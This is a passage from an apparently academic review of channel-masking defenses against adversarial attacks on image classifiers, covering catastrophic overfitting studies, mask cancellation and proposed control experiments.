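The CIFS plots for airplanes show such a change. In the plain network, the negatively relevant channels ranked from about 300th to 512th by weight. In the network trained with the sigmoid mask, they ranked from about 100th to 512th, so their number nearly doubled, from roughly 210 to 410. Training with CIFS therefore produced many more channels of the kind that the mask removes, rather than only switching off harmful channels that already existed.

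Gonçalves and colleagues found an extra group of weak activations on attacked images, but only in the network they had trained with their module.

Training can also cancel a mask. Suppose the mask always multiplies channel $k$ by $m_k$, and the next layer gives the channel a weight of $w_k$. If training changes that weight to $w_k / m_k$, the channel contributes

$$\frac{w_k}{m_k} \times m_k f_k = w_k f_k$$

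which is exactly what it contributed before. Weight decay discourages such large weights, but only a multiplier of zero rules them out. A mask that varies between images is harder to cancel, since one weight can't compensate for several multipliers. Still, a small multiplier doesn't by itself show that the network relies less on the channel.

In a 2026 ablation, Gonçalves and colleagues swapped the scaling factors for marked and unmarked channels in each of four formulas. This lowered AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.7 points. It is hard to tell from this small drop whether the choice of channels to shrink matters, because they don't say whether they retrained the network for each swap. If they did, the learned mask could have marked the opposite channels and largely undone the swap.

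### Evidence from catastrophic overfitting

The best evidence that a small group of channels can cause a loss of robustness comes from fast adversarial training, which saves time by using single-step attacks such as FGSM. During this training, the network's accuracy under PGD sometimes collapses abruptly. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, whereas robust overfitting is a gradual decline.

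In *Catastrophic Overfitting*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined the collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For each channel, they measured the squared difference between its activations on clean and attacked images. In the collapsed network, most channels in the layer they analysed changed little, but a few changed a lot, and these were the same few for different attacked images. In a network that had trained stably, the differences were close to zero in every channel.

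They then set the most affected channels of a collapsed network to zero. Accuracy on attacked images rose considerably, with only a slight loss on clean ones. When they lowered the threshold far enough to remove many more channels, clean accuracy fell sharply. Removing an equal number of channels chosen by variance, a criterion from earlier work, gave lower accuracy on both clean and attacked images, so the choice of channels mattered as well as the number.

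Zhao and colleagues computed the perturbations on the original network and reused them on the masked ones, so the result shows which channels those perturbations used but does not show that the masked networks are robust. An attacker who knew about the mask would attack the masked network directly and might succeed through the remaining channels.

#### Causing the collapse

Zhao and colleagues went beyond correlation by trying to cause the collapse in a network that would otherwise have trained stably. They selected the set $C$ of channels with the largest activation differences in one layer and added a term to the training loss:

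$$L_{\mathrm{co}} = L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(F_{\setminus C}(x+\delta),\, y\big) - \lambda \sum_{k \in C} D_k$$

Here $F_{\setminus C}$ is the network with those channels masked, $D_k$ is the activation difference in channel $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second part. The first part trains the network to classify attacked images correctly without the selected channels. The second part rewards larger activation differences in those channels.

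The network collapsed with the top 10% of channels. The top 1% was not enough, and training failed to converge with the top 20%. The network also had trouble converging when the 10% were chosen by variance. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to some of those channels carrying information about the image itself.

This is evidence that changes concentrated in a tenth of one layer's channels can destroy a network's robustness. But the added loss trains the network to confine the attack's effect to those channels, so the experiment shows that this confinement is possible, not that ordinary adversarial training produces it.

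#### Preventing the collapse

The opposite experiment is less channel-specific than the paper's summary suggests. To prevent the collapse, Zhao and colleagues penalised activation differences, but their formula sums the penalty over all the channels in a layer. They tried it at five places in the network. It worked at only one, and only when the penalty was strong enough. At the other four, the network either collapsed anyway or failed to train.

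They attribute this to that layer being more sensitive to the collapse. That is possible, but if activation differences were the general cause, a penalty should help in more than one layer. Success in one layer also doesn't show that the few most affected channels were responsible, because the penalty restrained the other channels too.

Preventing the collapse didn't clearly improve on the baseline method either. The networks were trained with perturbations of up to 12/255 and tested against attacks of up to 16/255. With the penalty, accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.72%, while the comparison table gives 27.23% for the baseline without it. The baseline figure presumably comes from a checkpoint saved before the collapse.

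#### How far the evidence carries over

Zhao and colleagues write that the channels of a collapsed network don't divide cleanly into those that carry image information and those that carry the attack, since masking always affects clean accuracy. In networks trained on noisy images, the attack changed many channels by similar amounts, and the researchers consider the two kinds of information nearly inseparable.

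CAS, CIFS and FSR start from networks trained with multi-step PGD, which resemble the stably trained networks in this study much more than the collapsed ones. The study therefore supports channel scores when attacks concentrate on a few channels, but gives less reason to expect them to work on the networks these defenses start from.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to exploit the collapse by adding random noise to the input of collapsed networks at test time. With noise, one such network kept 43.53% accuracy under AutoAttack and 88.45% on clean images. They say the noise disrupts the perturbation's effect on the few fragile channels. But they appear to have computed the perturbations without the noise, and the main paper describes no attack that averages over it. Stochastic activation pruning and random resizing also looked strong until attackers accounted for their randomness, so this defense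 needs to be tested against an attack that accounts for the noise.

### What a broken defense leaves open

Channels very probably differ in robustness, since the definition gives each channel its own value and nothing forces those values to be equal. The failure of CAS doesn't prove otherwise. Even if the channels differ greatly, CAS could have failed because its score ranks them badly, because the attacker can change the score, or because the network adapted to the mask.

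Masking might also fail to help even if channels differ in robustness. If robust and non-robust features are entangled, as the title of *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* suggests, a single channel may respond to both. Shrinking that channel would then weaken the robust signal along with the non-robust one.

A defense that works doesn't prove that its channel score is right. The extra losses may improve the rest of the network, as they mostly did for the amplification and attenuation module, or the mask may limit the network's capacity and slow overfitting.

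### Controls that would test a score

A few experiments could separate these explanations. Some of the studies already described include partial versions of them.

A random mask of equal size can test whether the channel score matters. The simplest version shuffles the multipliers among the channels, which keeps their distribution but removes their link to the score. The researcher should train a second network with the shuffled multipliers from the start, because shuffling them in a finished network that has adapted to the real mask would be unfair. The attacks on both networks should be equally strong. If the gains are similar, the score contributes little.

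Kim and colleagues ran a comparable test for FSR, and the learned scores beat a random selection of activations. Zhao and colleagues ran a related test, but they compared one score with another (variance) and reused old perturbations. A comparison with random selection would need several training runs, because a difference of one or two points can easily arise by chance.

A researcher could test fixed masks by measuring each channel's worst-case link to the label on held-out images, permanently setting the least robust channels to zero, and continuing adversarial training. Using zeros prevents the next layer from cancelling the mask. For comparison, a second network would lose the same number of channels chosen by relevance, and a third would lose the same number chosen at random. Because no perturbation can change these masks, ordinary strong attacks would give a fair comparison. If removing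 the least robust channels didn't help even with fixed masks, an image-by-image score meant to find the same channels would be unlikely to help.

Attacks aimed at the channel score show whether a gain survives when the attacker tries to change the mask. Yan and colleagues ran such attacks on both CAS and CIFS, but for CIFS they didn't try to push the true class out of the top two. Reporting how much the mask changes under each attack would also be useful. If accuracy falls while the mask stays nearly the same, either the score resisted the attack but marked the wrong channels, or the attacker could succeed through the remaining channels.

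**Masks taken from the clean input.** Here the researcher calculates the mask from the clean image and applies it to the attacked one:

$$\tilde f(x + \delta) = m(x) \odot f(x + \delta)$$

The attack has to target this combination, with the mask held fixed. A real defense couldn't use this mask because it wouldn't have the clean image, but the experiment shows how well the score would work if nobody could corrupt it. If there were a large gain with the clean mask that disappeared with the ordinary one, the score would be finding useful channels but be too easy to change. If there were no gain even with the clean mask, protecting the score from attack would be pointless. The papers on CAS, CIFS and the amplification and attenuation module don't report this experiment.

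For CAS, the clean-mask test needs its own control. The mask depends on the predicted class, which is correct for most clean images, so the mask would usually pass the correct answer to the later layers. Accuracy could rise sharply even if the CAS weights had nothing to do with robustness. A fair control would be another network trained with a different fixed random mask for each class. Those masks would reveal the class just as clearly, so only a gain beyond theirs would count in favour of the CAS weights.
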